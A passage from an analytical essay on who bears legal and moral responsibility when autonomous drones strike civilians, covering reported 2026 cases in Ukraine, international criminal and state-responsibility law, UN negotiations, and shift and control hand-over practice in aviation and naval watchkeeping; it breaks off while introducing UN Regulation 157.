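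Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility are the freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act on one's intentions. A commander who receives only partial information, chosen to serve someone else's agenda, does not meet these conditions, just as a patient's directive loses its force if doctors misled the patient. She suggests as a general rule that more senior commanders should understand the directives of the systems under them and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying those systems. This improves on the blank cheque because commanders have to understand what they are accepting responsibility for.

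A directive also provides evidence about blame. If it records that the weapon is expected to hit one civilian vehicle by mistake in every 40 attacks, the commander cannot later say that such a loss was unforeseeable. The same evidence gives a good defence to a commander who prepared carefully and set sensible limits. Signing the directive does not in itself make a commander guilty.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison is also a warning. Advance care directives have been used for decades, but much evidence shows that they do not reliably lead to the results that matter to patients. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and people find it hard to discuss enough possibilities in enough depth. War is at least as unpredictable, and an enemy will try to make it more so. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as a truck with 95 per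 cent confidence. She replies that machines, unlike patients, do not change their minds, and that people can limit what machines do. But a machine that cannot depart from its instructions will also follow them when they no longer make sense. A directive is most convincing for short periods and simple surroundings, where the gap argument was already weakest.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

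The strike of 6 July 2026 shows that little may depend on the software's part of the decision. Most public information about the drone comes from the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds details of the crash. Some of the resulting claims are much better supported than others.

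| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A drone exploded near the petrol station and killed three people | Casualty reports; the victims' ages, and the name of a 19-year-old student among them | Established |
| Drones of this type carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Wreckage that reporters photographed; Nvidia recognized the modules | Established for the photographed drones, which did not include the one that killed the three |
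| Nobody steered the drone by radio | No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six it flew in | Strong inference |
| Software chose the final aim point | Code listing the kinds of object it would attack | Inference from Ukrainian experts' reading of the code |
| It was aiming at propane tanks | The software's training to recognize such objects | Weaker inference |
| Operators had sent it to the petrol station | Stored terrain images that could keep it on a set course, and where it came down | Inference, with no public Russian confirmation |

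Some drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, so a missing antenna does not by itself prove autonomy. None of these accounts mentions a cable. The code is more direct evidence that the software could choose targets, but only investigators from Ukraine, one side in the war, have examined it.

Tom's Hardware and The Insider both report that the drone never reached the object it had selected. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If that is right, the three people died because an armed drone crashed in a residential area on its way to a target, not because software chose the wrong target.

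Whoever sent the drone to the petrol station had already decided to attack it, and anyone can foresee that people will be at a petrol station. The software may have only chosen between a propane tank and a fuel pump. Deciding to attack a petrol station does not require artificial intelligence, and Russian forces have also done so with drones guided by a pilot. Gwara Media's *Russian fiber-optic FPV drone hits gas station in Kharkiv, injures woman* reports one such attack the next morning.

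If the reporting is correct, people chose the petrol station and the software worked out the details. Robillard's reply therefore describes this case better than the statement to the New York Times by Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, that "machines are making decisions to strike". The same people are responsible under Himmelreich's account, because the drone would not have crashed there if they had sent it somewhere else. Schulzke would also hold responsible whoever judged the steering software good enough to fly an explosive between apartment buildings. Sparrow's premise that nobody could foresee the deaths is false in this case.

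By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, the drone may have responded quite well to its senders' wishes until it hit the wall, even though those wishes were the problem. No one outside the Russian forces has publicly named the person who chose the station. This lack of evidence makes it difficult to hold anyone to account, but it is not a responsibility gap.

### The reported Ukrainian test

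The other event was a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters to the front in what the supplier called "Terminator mode". New Scientist made it public about two years later, on 10 June 2026, the date given in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

The only source for this account is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". According to Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before searching for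 targets.

Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. Nobody recorded the attacks, so the unit later sent piloted drones to look at the area, and these found what he described as a couple of soldiers and one truck. That the autonomous drones killed the soldiers is inferred from what the pilots saw afterwards. Near an active front, artillery or another drone could have killed them. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions, and the government has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy did make the claim, and the test plausibly took place, but it is less certain that the autonomous drones killed anyone.

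Reports also differ over how the drones lost their link. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that they cut it themselves, while Homeland Security Newswire says that they "were cut off", which could suggest jamming. Kokhanovskyy's description fits a planned operation without contact. The difference affects what a commander can say in defence. If jamming cut the link, the commander might have expected a supervisor to catch most errors, but jamming is common enough in this war that this defence is not very strong. A commander who planned to operate without a link cannot claim to have relied on one.

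If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the people who launched the drones expected them to destroy everything in the area, even though they did not know which soldier or truck the drones would find. They are therefore responsible for choosing that area and for whatever was in it. The premise that nobody could foresee the result is also false here, but for a different reason than on the road. There the commander could estimate how often the drones would make mistakes, whereas here the launch decision covered everyone the drones might see.

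That makes responsibility easier to assign and the use of the drones harder to justify. A weapon that attacks everything it sees responds to hardly any of the reasons that should matter to the people who send it. It would attack a medic, a wounded soldier, someone trying to surrender or a resident who had stayed behind. Its users could have acceptable control over it only if they had good grounds to believe that no such people were in the area and that nobody would enter it during the search. The published accounts do not cover what the unit knew about this.

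They do not name the officer who approved the test either. Kokhanovskyy understood the technology and has spoken about it openly, but supplying a weapon and describing its use is not the same as accepting responsibility for a launch. An officer who had accepted that responsibility with an advance control directive could have explained why they chose the area and what they had checked. But without video or a log, that officer could not have said whom the ten drones attacked or whether any of those people were trying to surrender.

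## What law and military rules say about who answers for a strike

An advance control directive may serve as evidence in court, but courts apply their own tests, which differ for each person who had a part in destroying the lorry.

The criminal tests come mainly from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The offence that fits best is intentionally directing an attack against civilian objects or, if someone was in the lorry, against civilians. Nobody needs to have been hurt, because, as Gaeta (2024) explains in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, the statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct alone, whereas Additional Protocol I treats them as grave breaches only if they cause death or serious injury. She also notes that the statute's list of crimes for civil wars leaves out attacks on civilian objects. If the drones were guarding a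 road in a civil war and the lorry was empty, an ICC prosecutor could not use this offence.

| Candidate | Legal route | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Committing a war crime (Rome Statute, Articles 25 and 30) | The supervisor carried out the attack, meant to do so, and knew the lorry was civilian |
| Commander | The same | The same, for a commander who sent the drones out and left |
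| Commander | Command responsibility (Rome Statute, Article 28; Additional Protocol I, Article 86) | A subordinate committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
| Planner | Precautions (Additional Protocol I, Article 57) | The planner failed to do what was feasible to spare civilians |
| Developer | Assisting a war crime (Rome Statute, Article 25) | Someone committed a crime, and the developer helped in order to make it easier |
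| State | State responsibility | The conduct counts as the state's own and breached its obligations |

### The supervisor

Under Article 25, a person can be guilty of a crime for committing it alone, jointly or through someone else, for ordering or assisting it, or for contributing to a group that commits it. Article 30 also requires intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. The person must have meant to do the act and been aware of the circumstances that made it criminal, such as the lorry being civilian.

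Because the supervisor did not launch anything, a prosecutor would have to argue that letting the 10 seconds run out amounted to attacking, and the Rome Statute has no general provision on crimes by omission. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I might help the prosecutor, because it requires people to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But the supervisor had about four seconds for each vehicle, and nothing suggests that this became apparent. With so little time, it is very unlikely that the supervisor knew the lorry was civilian, so a war crimes charge would almost certainly fail. The case would be much stronger against a supervisor who recognized a civilian lorry and deliberately let the time run out.

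Civilian law can be stricter with people who supervise machines. Gaeta describes a 2019 case near Los Angeles in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people. A court convicted the driver, who was supposed to stay alert while the software steered. The comparison with supervising a weapon is limited, because vehicular homicide does not require an intention to kill and the driver had only one road to watch.

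Military discipline also has a lower threshold than war crimes law. Under American military law, negligence is enough for dereliction of duty, so a supervisor who missed the lorry while looking at a phone could be punished without being a war criminal. A supervisor who was working through 30 nominations as fast as possible would have a good defence.

### Who attacks when the weapon picks the target

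The commander was not watching at 06:04, and no person chose the lorry. If that means nobody attacked it, the criminal case fails before anyone considers intent.

Gaeta sets aside the idea that an autonomous weapon itself commits the crime and concludes that whoever uses it for an attack performs the attack. The software may find, select and strike the object, but in law the weapon remains a means of warfare. Gaeta considers three views of what counts as an act in criminal law. Gabriel Hallevy has argued that any physical performance counts, willed or not, so a robot that moves its arm performs an act. The traditional view is that an act requires a will, which software carrying out an algorithm written by people does not have. Another school defines acts by their social significance, and machines have not yet acquired enough of it for their behaviour to count as their own.

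Gaeta argues that someone can "direct" an attack against a lorry they had never heard of. The argument rests on the ICC's Elements of Crimes, the document that breaks each offence into its parts. It lists directing an attack as one element and the civilian status of the target as another. If "directing" already meant aiming at civilians, the second element would add nothing. A missile that malfunctions and hits a house is still part of an attack by the people who fired it, and their guilt depends on their state of mind.

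Gaeta uses "user" to mean either the operator or the commander who decides to use the weapon. For the road watch, the commander is the better candidate because he or she set the profile, the area and the hours and sent the drones out. Gaeta suggests that "directing" an attack covers every step of deciding on it, while "launching" one may be limited to the actual use of force. "Directing" therefore better describes the role of a commander who made all the important choices before 06:00.

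Her account is persuasive because rejecting it would let an army avoid criminal law by automating the last step of an attack. Under her account, the commander's guilt depends almost entirely on what the commander knew and intended.

### Whether recklessness is enough

A commander who sends drones to destroy army trucks does not want them to hit a civilian lorry. If one does, a prosecutor could usually prove at most recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. International courts have not treated recklessness consistently.

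In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. Gaeta reads the judgment as requiring intent to attack, but only recklessness about whether the people attacked were civilians. The judges wrote that the attacker "should have been aware" of their civilian status, a phrase that arguably covers carelessness too. A Bosnian court took a similar view in 2009. The ICC's stricter Elements of Crimes require intent on both points, although states disagreed about this when they drafted them.

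Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, describes the ICC's choice as "either/or" in an article that Gaeta quotes. The court can punish most indiscriminate attacks if the crime of intentionally attacking civilians includes the most serious kinds of risk-taking, but most of them fall outside the statute if the crime requires intent in the strict sense. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) treats the question as unsettled and says that autonomous weapons revive it because they are unpredictable.

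Suppose the commander in the road example knew from tests that one nomination in 40 would be wrong and that the supervisor would stop four out of five wrong nominations. Each nomination would then have a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in an attack on a civilian vehicle. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in 200 nominations is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the link were jammed all day, the supervisor could not stop any of them, and the chance would rise to more than 99 per cent.

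Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2014, the ICC's appeals judges took this to mean virtual certainty. A 63 per cent chance is well short of that, so the commander of the supervised watch might be reckless but would probably not be guilty at the ICC. A commander who knew the figures and also knew that the drones would have no link all day is more likely to be guilty.

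Even that commander could argue that they knew the drones would hit some civilian vehicle, but never knew that any particular vehicle was civilian. Article 30 defines knowledge of a circumstance as awareness that it exists. It is uncertain how a court would rule. Gaeta thinks that someone could have intent when they attack with a weapon that has already hit things its users did not mean to hit, and she warns against assuming that every "unintended engagement" is unintended in criminal law.

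A prosecutor could instead charge the crime of launching an attack while knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. This charge does not require that anyone wanted to hit civilians, but at the ICC it applies only to international conflicts. Even if the judges treated the whole watch as one attack, they would be unlikely to find the harm clearly excessive, because they would be weighing one lorry, or five civilian vehicles without the supervisor, against 195 military vehicles.

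### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Command responsibility looks promising because it does not require the commander to have intended the crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if the crimes resulted from a failure to control those forces properly. The commander must also have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to report them to the competent authorities. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I is similar, but it applies to superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach.

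Both treaties hold a commander responsible for a subordinate only when the subordinate has done wrong. A drone cannot commit a crime, because it has neither intent nor knowledge, and in this case the supervisor did not commit one either. The duty to punish makes no sense for a machine, since a commander can ground a drone but cannot court-martial it.

Command responsibility still applies when a subordinate is guilty of a crime. If the head of a drone unit knowingly released weapons that would attack everyone in a village, and the brigade commander heard of the plan and did nothing, the brigade commander could be liable in the ordinary way. Miller points out in *Command Responsibility* that this liability extends to every level of command and to the civilian leadership of the military. Commanders also have a duty to seek out reasonably available information, so they cannot avoid liability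 by not asking.

Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in 2021, proposes to adapt the doctrine into a standard for designing and using these weapons. Commanders answer for an operation as a whole, he argues, even though they have never controlled each pull of the trigger. Diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" but haven't agreed what it means, and Miller argues that it should mean the control a responsible commander needs. Under his standard, the weapon must allow commanders to understand its abilities and limits and explain them to their forces, to restrict at least when and where it operates, and to investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

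He imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. The commander might keep it on stretches of road far from towns, use it when civilian traffic is light, and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, she might add protected areas where it cannot fire, or assign a human to supervise it. If the mission is lawful only with supervision, she must be able to order the weapon to stop attacking when jamming cuts it off from its supervisor. If the weapon cannot take such an order, she has to plan as if nobody will supervise it.

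By this standard, the jamming variant of the worked case is hard to defend. Supervision reduced the wrong attacks from five to one, so the commander needed a good reason to let the drones continue unsupervised. If the commander had no way to tell the drones to stop, Miller would have the commander plan the whole twelve hours as an unsupervised mission, probably on a shorter stretch of road.

Some critics see a loophole when a commander takes every reasonable precaution and the weapon still does something nobody could have foreseen. Miller accepts that the commander is not liable in that case, and compares it to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of a hidden fault. But the commander must then report and investigate the failure, and cannot call the next one unforeseeable. If investigators cannot explain why the software acted as it did, commanders will have to restrict the weapon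 severely or give it up. On the road, the duty to report and investigate could arise within minutes of 06:04, as soon as anyone told the commander that the drones had destroyed a civilian lorry.

Miller probably overstates his claim that only a first failure can be unforeseeable, since complicated software can fail in a new way each time. He also writes that a commander who failed to prevent a weapon's improper use of force may be criminally liable, citing the rules on command responsibility, but those rules require a crime by a subordinate. An investigation along Miller's lines would reveal a fault in the commander's own conduct, and punishing that requires a different legal basis, such as the commander's own attack or a national offence of negligence. Miller's three requirements help decide whether the commander behaved properly, but they do not close the gap in Article 28.

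### The planner and the developer

Article 57 imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify targets and choose means and methods of attack that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. These duties can apply to a staff officer who set the 10-second window while planning the watch, even if the officer never entered the control station.

If two weapons would bring the same military advantage, planners must also use the one that puts civilians at less risk. Miller discusses a commander who could attack tanks on a road with helicopters instead of autonomous weapons. The helicopters might be safer for civilians, but she may need their crews in the towns, where it is harder to tell soldiers from residents. In the lorry case, an investigator could ask whether the same drones could have guarded the road equally well if they had been set to wait for a person's approval.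 If so, whoever chose the veto arrangement would have to explain why.

A careless planner may have broken the law of war without committing a war crime. Bo and colleagues observe that failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under international law. The planner may face discipline at home, and the state may have to answer for the breach.

Developers are even less likely to face a criminal trial. Gaeta believes that a programmer cannot in principle be responsible for war crimes when a system fails, since a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict and programmers usually work in peacetime. Bo disagrees in a chapter that Gaeta cites, arguing that programmers partly decide how the weapon will comply with the law and that their choices continue to control it after someone else has activated it. In Bo's view, they could therefore be responsible if they were able to understand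 and foresee the risk of a crime. Gaeta's objection is weaker for engineers who retrain a classifier during a war for use on a particular front.

Charging the engineers as accomplices would also be difficult. Article 25 requires that they helped for the purpose of facilitating a crime, and here there may have been no crime. An engineer who hid a bad test result to save a contract acted for a different purpose, and probably faces a greater legal risk from national fraud laws.

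Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Gaeta also suggests that a serious failure to check could be a crime if this duty bound the individuals who develop and acquire weapons as well as states. She presents this as an idea lawyers still have to explore.

### The state

The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 4 of those rules, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, where the case demands, liable to pay compensation.

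Bérénice Boutin argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons complicate this because a state is responsible only if human conduct caused the breach. Where an operator can override the weapon but has little real chance to do so, she considers the relevant conduct to be the decisions of the political and military leaders who authorized the weapon and set its parameters. The road watch fits this description while the link is working. Where nobody can intervene, she considers the connection between human conduct and the breach too weak, and suggests treating the weapon as operating under the state's direction and control.

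Gaeta rejects the whole approach. She argues that if the decision to use a supervised weapon is a sufficient cause, the decision to use an unsupervised one should be too. Her more fundamental objection is that attribution does not depend on causation. The commission adopted the view of its rapporteur Roberto Ago that the law assigns conduct to the state because the people involved were performing its functions. Soldiers sent the drones out, so the attack was attributable to the state whether or not the link was working. Gaeta has the better argument, though the state is also responsible under Boutin's approach.

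The claimant must still show that the attack breached the law. Some writers think the rules on targeting implicitly allow for honest and reasonable mistakes. If they are right and everyone took proper care, destroying the lorry was not a violation, and the state does not owe the owner reparation under these rules. Gaeta disagrees, at least about the prohibition on attacking civilians, which she thinks a state can breach by mistake. The state might plead *force majeure*, an excuse for events beyond its control, but she doubts that a weapon's malfunction would meet the strict conditions.

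Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a way to avoid this dispute in *War Torts* (2016). She observed that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law does not cover such cases, because it exists to condemn guilty people. Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, developed to handle the accidents of the Industrial Revolution, and Crootof wants an equivalent for war. States would be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, and victims would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

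This would spare the lorry's owner the hardest part of a claim, which is finding out who set the 10-second window and what the supervisor saw. Only the army can supply those facts. The state would also have a financial reason to test its classifiers and keep drones off busy roads. However, a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost, and a strike on a single lorry might not count as a serious violation. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that oppose any new treaty on these weapons are unlikely to accept automatic liability for them. Still, it is the only remedy discussed here that is designed for a case in which nobody did anything wrong.

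### American and British rules

Armed forces also have their own rules, which usually apply before a strike rather than after it. The main American one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. In January 2023 the department replaced the 2012 version, which Miller quotes, but kept the loosely defined standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces use them. Supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. If the road drones were American, an investigator could ask for the review or the waiver, which would name the people who accepted the drones' known weaknesses. The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and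 area consistent with what their commanders and operators intend. If they can't, they must stop or seek further input from an operator.

It is a policy that the department can change without new legislation, and breaking it is not in itself a war crime. But it helps show what care a commander was supposed to take.

In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine to include the possibility of artificial intelligence initiating actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon has stated that commanders remain in charge. Both can be true, as they were on the road, where the commander chose the mission, the drones initiated every attack and the supervisor monitored them. But the Pentagon's statement is about authority. A court would still need to know what the commander understood about the drones, and the statement does not settle what duty a supervisor has when there is too little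 time to monitor properly.

Britain's standard is more specific about the forms of control it accepts. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. If the commander had set suitable limits for the jammed drones, the commander's involvement could satisfy the policy.

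### The UN experts' report of September 2026

The expert group's final report is the closest thing to a common position among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, though it is not binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described it a week after its adoption, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The report requires control and human judgment to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and it explains how people exercise that control and judgment. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, and it includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

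Italy's delegate said at the same meeting that people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. "Indirectly" seems to cover a commander who sets a target profile and then has no further contact with the weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record shortly before the report's adoption that the words should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase. A state could therefore endorse the report and still use drones with no supervisor.

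The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording later changed to "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The December draft also recommended that a human assess the legal obligations, that weapons operate within a defined perimeter, and that states limit how many attacks a system may carry out on its own. Limiting attacks per minute, instead of over the whole mission, would have slowed the burst at 06:04.

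The same draft would have had states ensure that individuals answer for the use of these weapons, partly by operating them within a responsible chain of human command. It would also have had states provide understandable displays and training, and have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations. The reference to a chain of command was still in the text on 3 September, the day before adoption, when Armenia's delegate welcomed it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also an automatic transcript. The chair said he had changed other paragraphs because states have different legal obligations, and had shortened one to avoid interfering in their internal matters.

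Several elements did not survive the negotiations, apart from the references to predictability, explainability and traceability, whose loss matters mainly for record-keeping.

| Element in the December 2025 draft or the discussions | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A duty not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | The chair deleted it, because "shall" sounded like a treaty and "should" might weaken existing duties |
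| Legal review of weapons after significant modification | France listed it as missing; the United States said the group had run out of time |
| Limits on a system changing its own mission parameters | France listed it as missing |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Panama regretted its absence |
| Practical guidance on applying human judgment and control | Panama regretted its absence |

Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute to a text the group had worked on for three years. France was more satisfied, but said states still had to decide how accountability would operate in practice. The report supports the principle that people must answer for these weapons, but it does not show how to divide responsibility for the strike on the lorry between the commander, the supervisor and the planner, a large omission for someone investigating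 a strike.

### The mandate to develop an instrument by 2028

The word "develop" in the November 2026 mandate was a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to "negotiate". According to Anews, the expert group is also to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

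Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons. At the September meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions and said the weapons could reduce the harm war does. Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. That would let an army call a 10-second veto adequate control without defending the choice to anyone else.

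The United States has also opposed binding rules, but its delegation was more positive about the expert group and praised the report's paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. It asked for more time, with subgroups for particular legal and technical problems, and wanted states to voluntarily share how they carry out their existing obligations. The argument for this approach is that diplomats cannot write sensible rules for a technology whose military uses they do not yet understand in detail. But voluntary exchanges depend on armies disclosing how they use their weapons, which they seldom like doing.

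Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. It insisted that each "must" in the text binds a state only as far as that state's existing obligations go, and it does not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. In the road case, a lawyer cannot rely on Article 57 or Article 91 of the protocol against such a state. The lawyer has to show that customary law, which develops from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty, contains the same rule.

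Most states want a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations before the November conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way, which will weaken the law. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments.

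The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the November outcome and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked for a one-year negotiating mandate. The three groups argued that without a mandate, further discussion would stall while armies kept developing and deploying the weapons.

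Existing law does cover the lorry strike, as Russia argues, because the state is responsible for what its drones do and the planner had duties before the watch began. But supporters of a treaty are right that the law is too vague about what those duties require when a weapon selects the target. A new protocol could limit the area, duration and targets of such a mission, and commanders who exceeded those limits would find it harder to argue that they had acted reasonably. The protocol would not amend the Rome Statute, so the ICC would still have to decide whether a reckless commander is a war criminal.

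## What a hand-over of control must contain

The supervisor had held the watch for four minutes when the drones destroyed the lorry at 06:04. Article 57 does not specify what the colleague should have told them at 06:00, or exactly when the watch became theirs. Pilots, naval officers and carmakers have had to settle both questions in their own work, and an army could adopt much of what they do.

The change at 06:00 was a shift hand-over, which transfers supervision from one person to another. A control hand-over transfers targeting authority from a person to the system, or back. The commander transferred it to the system by activating the drones. If a supervisor could switch the drones to a mode in which they attack only with approval, doing so would transfer it back to a person. The 10-second veto window is not a control hand-over, because it only lets the supervisor object and leaves the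 authority to attack with the system.

A complete shift hand-over transfers the task of watching the screen, the authority to stop an attack, the knowledge needed to use that authority, and responsibility for the result. Any of these can be transferred without the others. A supervisor who sits down while a colleague is still logged in has taken over the task but may be unable to stop an attack. A supervisor who can stop an attack but does not know that a convoy of food lorries is due lacks the knowledge to use that authority. If a supervisor signs for the watch without a briefing, they accept responsibility for work they cannot yet do properly.

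### Pilots and naval officers

Pilots hand over control with a spoken exchange that takes a few seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommended it after numerous accidents in which pilots failed to make clear who was flying. An instructor handing over to a student says, "You have the flight controls." The student replies, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The instructor should also look to check that the student has hold of the controls. When giving them back, the student keeps flying until the instructor has said, "I have the flight controls," so that someone is always flying.

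Having two people on the controls is also a problem. In *You have the flight controls*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, an examiner recalls a candidate whose hands and feet kept creeping back to the controls during a test. The examiner concludes that both pilots should know who is *not* supposed to be in control.

The spoken exchange transfers the task and the authority. It can leave out the knowledge because both pilots have been sitting in the same cockpit. Someone who has just arrived needs much more, and naval procedure provides it. A U.S. Navy training text describes how one officer relieves another:

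1. The incoming officer arrives early enough to learn the situation, inspects the equipment, and reads the log back to their own last watch.
2. They report, "I am ready to relieve you."
3. The outgoing officer gives a status report, and the incoming officer tours the watch station.
4. The outgoing officer completes the briefing, including orders not yet carried out and events expected soon, and answers questions.
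5. Once fully satisfied, the incoming officer says, "I relieve you." Responsibility passes at this moment.
6. The outgoing officer replies, "I stand relieved," and signs the log before leaving.

The incoming officer first says that they are ready to take over, then says that they are taking over, and most of the briefing happens between these two statements. Both officers must make sure that the incoming officer knows about anything unusual, so neither can excuse an omission by blaming the other.

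Either officer can also stop the hand-over. Under the U.S. Navy's regulations on shipboard organization, *OPNAVINST 3120.32D* (2012), people on watch remain responsible until they are properly relieved. An incoming officer must decline to take over if the situation justifies it, until the commanding officer or another competent authority has given guidance. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping (Training, Certification and Safe Manning) Regulations, 2021* (acts.co.za, 2021) forbid the outgoing officer to hand over to someone who is obviously incapable. Merchant officers also wait to change the watch while the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard.

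They have good reason to wait, since the U.S. Navy text warns that the ability to handle emergencies and tactical decisions drops significantly while a watch is changing. On the road, 30 nominations began to arrive three minutes after the supervisor took over.

### Two drones lost after a transfer

Remote crews can follow the spoken part of a hand-over correctly and still lose the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes how this happened to an MQ-9A Reaper in May 2017. One crew flew the drone by satellite during its mission, and a second crew near the airfield took over to land it. The second crew gained control at about 20:03 and confirmed that the hand-over was complete.

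The next step was to replace the drone's emergency mission, the route it flies by itself if it loses contact. The pilot announced that the new route had been sent, and later recalled seeing the display message that indicates transmission. A recording showed that the message had appeared once, but the drone never adopted the new route. The crew then switched off the satellite modem, which was common practice. This freed the first crew for other work, but it also meant that they could no longer take back control of the drone.

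At about 20:25, another Reaper transmitting on the ground drowned out the drone's signal. The crew cut their own link, as the emergency procedure required, expecting the drone to follow their route. It instead followed the old waypoints that the first crew had not deleted, and flew away from the airfield. It did not have enough fuel to reach them all and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the signal failed. Nobody was hurt.

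The second crew had the task and the authority, and believed they had the knowledge. But the first crew's instructions were still on board and took effect once nobody could intervene. On the road, a supervisor could likewise take over drones without knowing what they will do if jamming cuts the link. The briefing should therefore include the lost-link setting read from the drones, because someone's memory of what they sent may be wrong.

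The other accident shows a fault in the controls. In April 2006 a US border patrol drone, a Predator B, crashed within 100 yards of a house in Arizona. The NTSB, the US body that investigates transport accidents, reported in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) that the pilot's console froze and the pilot switched control to a second, nearly identical one. A camera operator had been using the second console and had left the lever for the camera's iris in its middle position. Once that console controlled the aircraft, the same lever controlled the fuel, and the middle position shut off the engine.

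The pilot did not use the checklist, which required matching the levers before switching. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, an entry in an aviation safety library, adds that the checklist also called for a pilot at each console, and that the pilot described being in a hurry. The NTSB found that the pilot could probably have restarted the engine if the display had made the failure obvious. A Coast Guard crew had shut down a similar drone's engine in the same way in 2004.

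After the crash, someone proposed a design that would block the transfer whenever the two sets of levers disagreed. This is more reliable than a checklist, because people are most likely to skip one in an emergency. The supervisor's station could likewise block a new login until the incoming supervisor's veto has stopped a test nomination.

### Cars that ask the driver to take over

A control hand-over has to deal with a person who may not respond at all. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. When such a system needs the driver back, it issues a transition demand:

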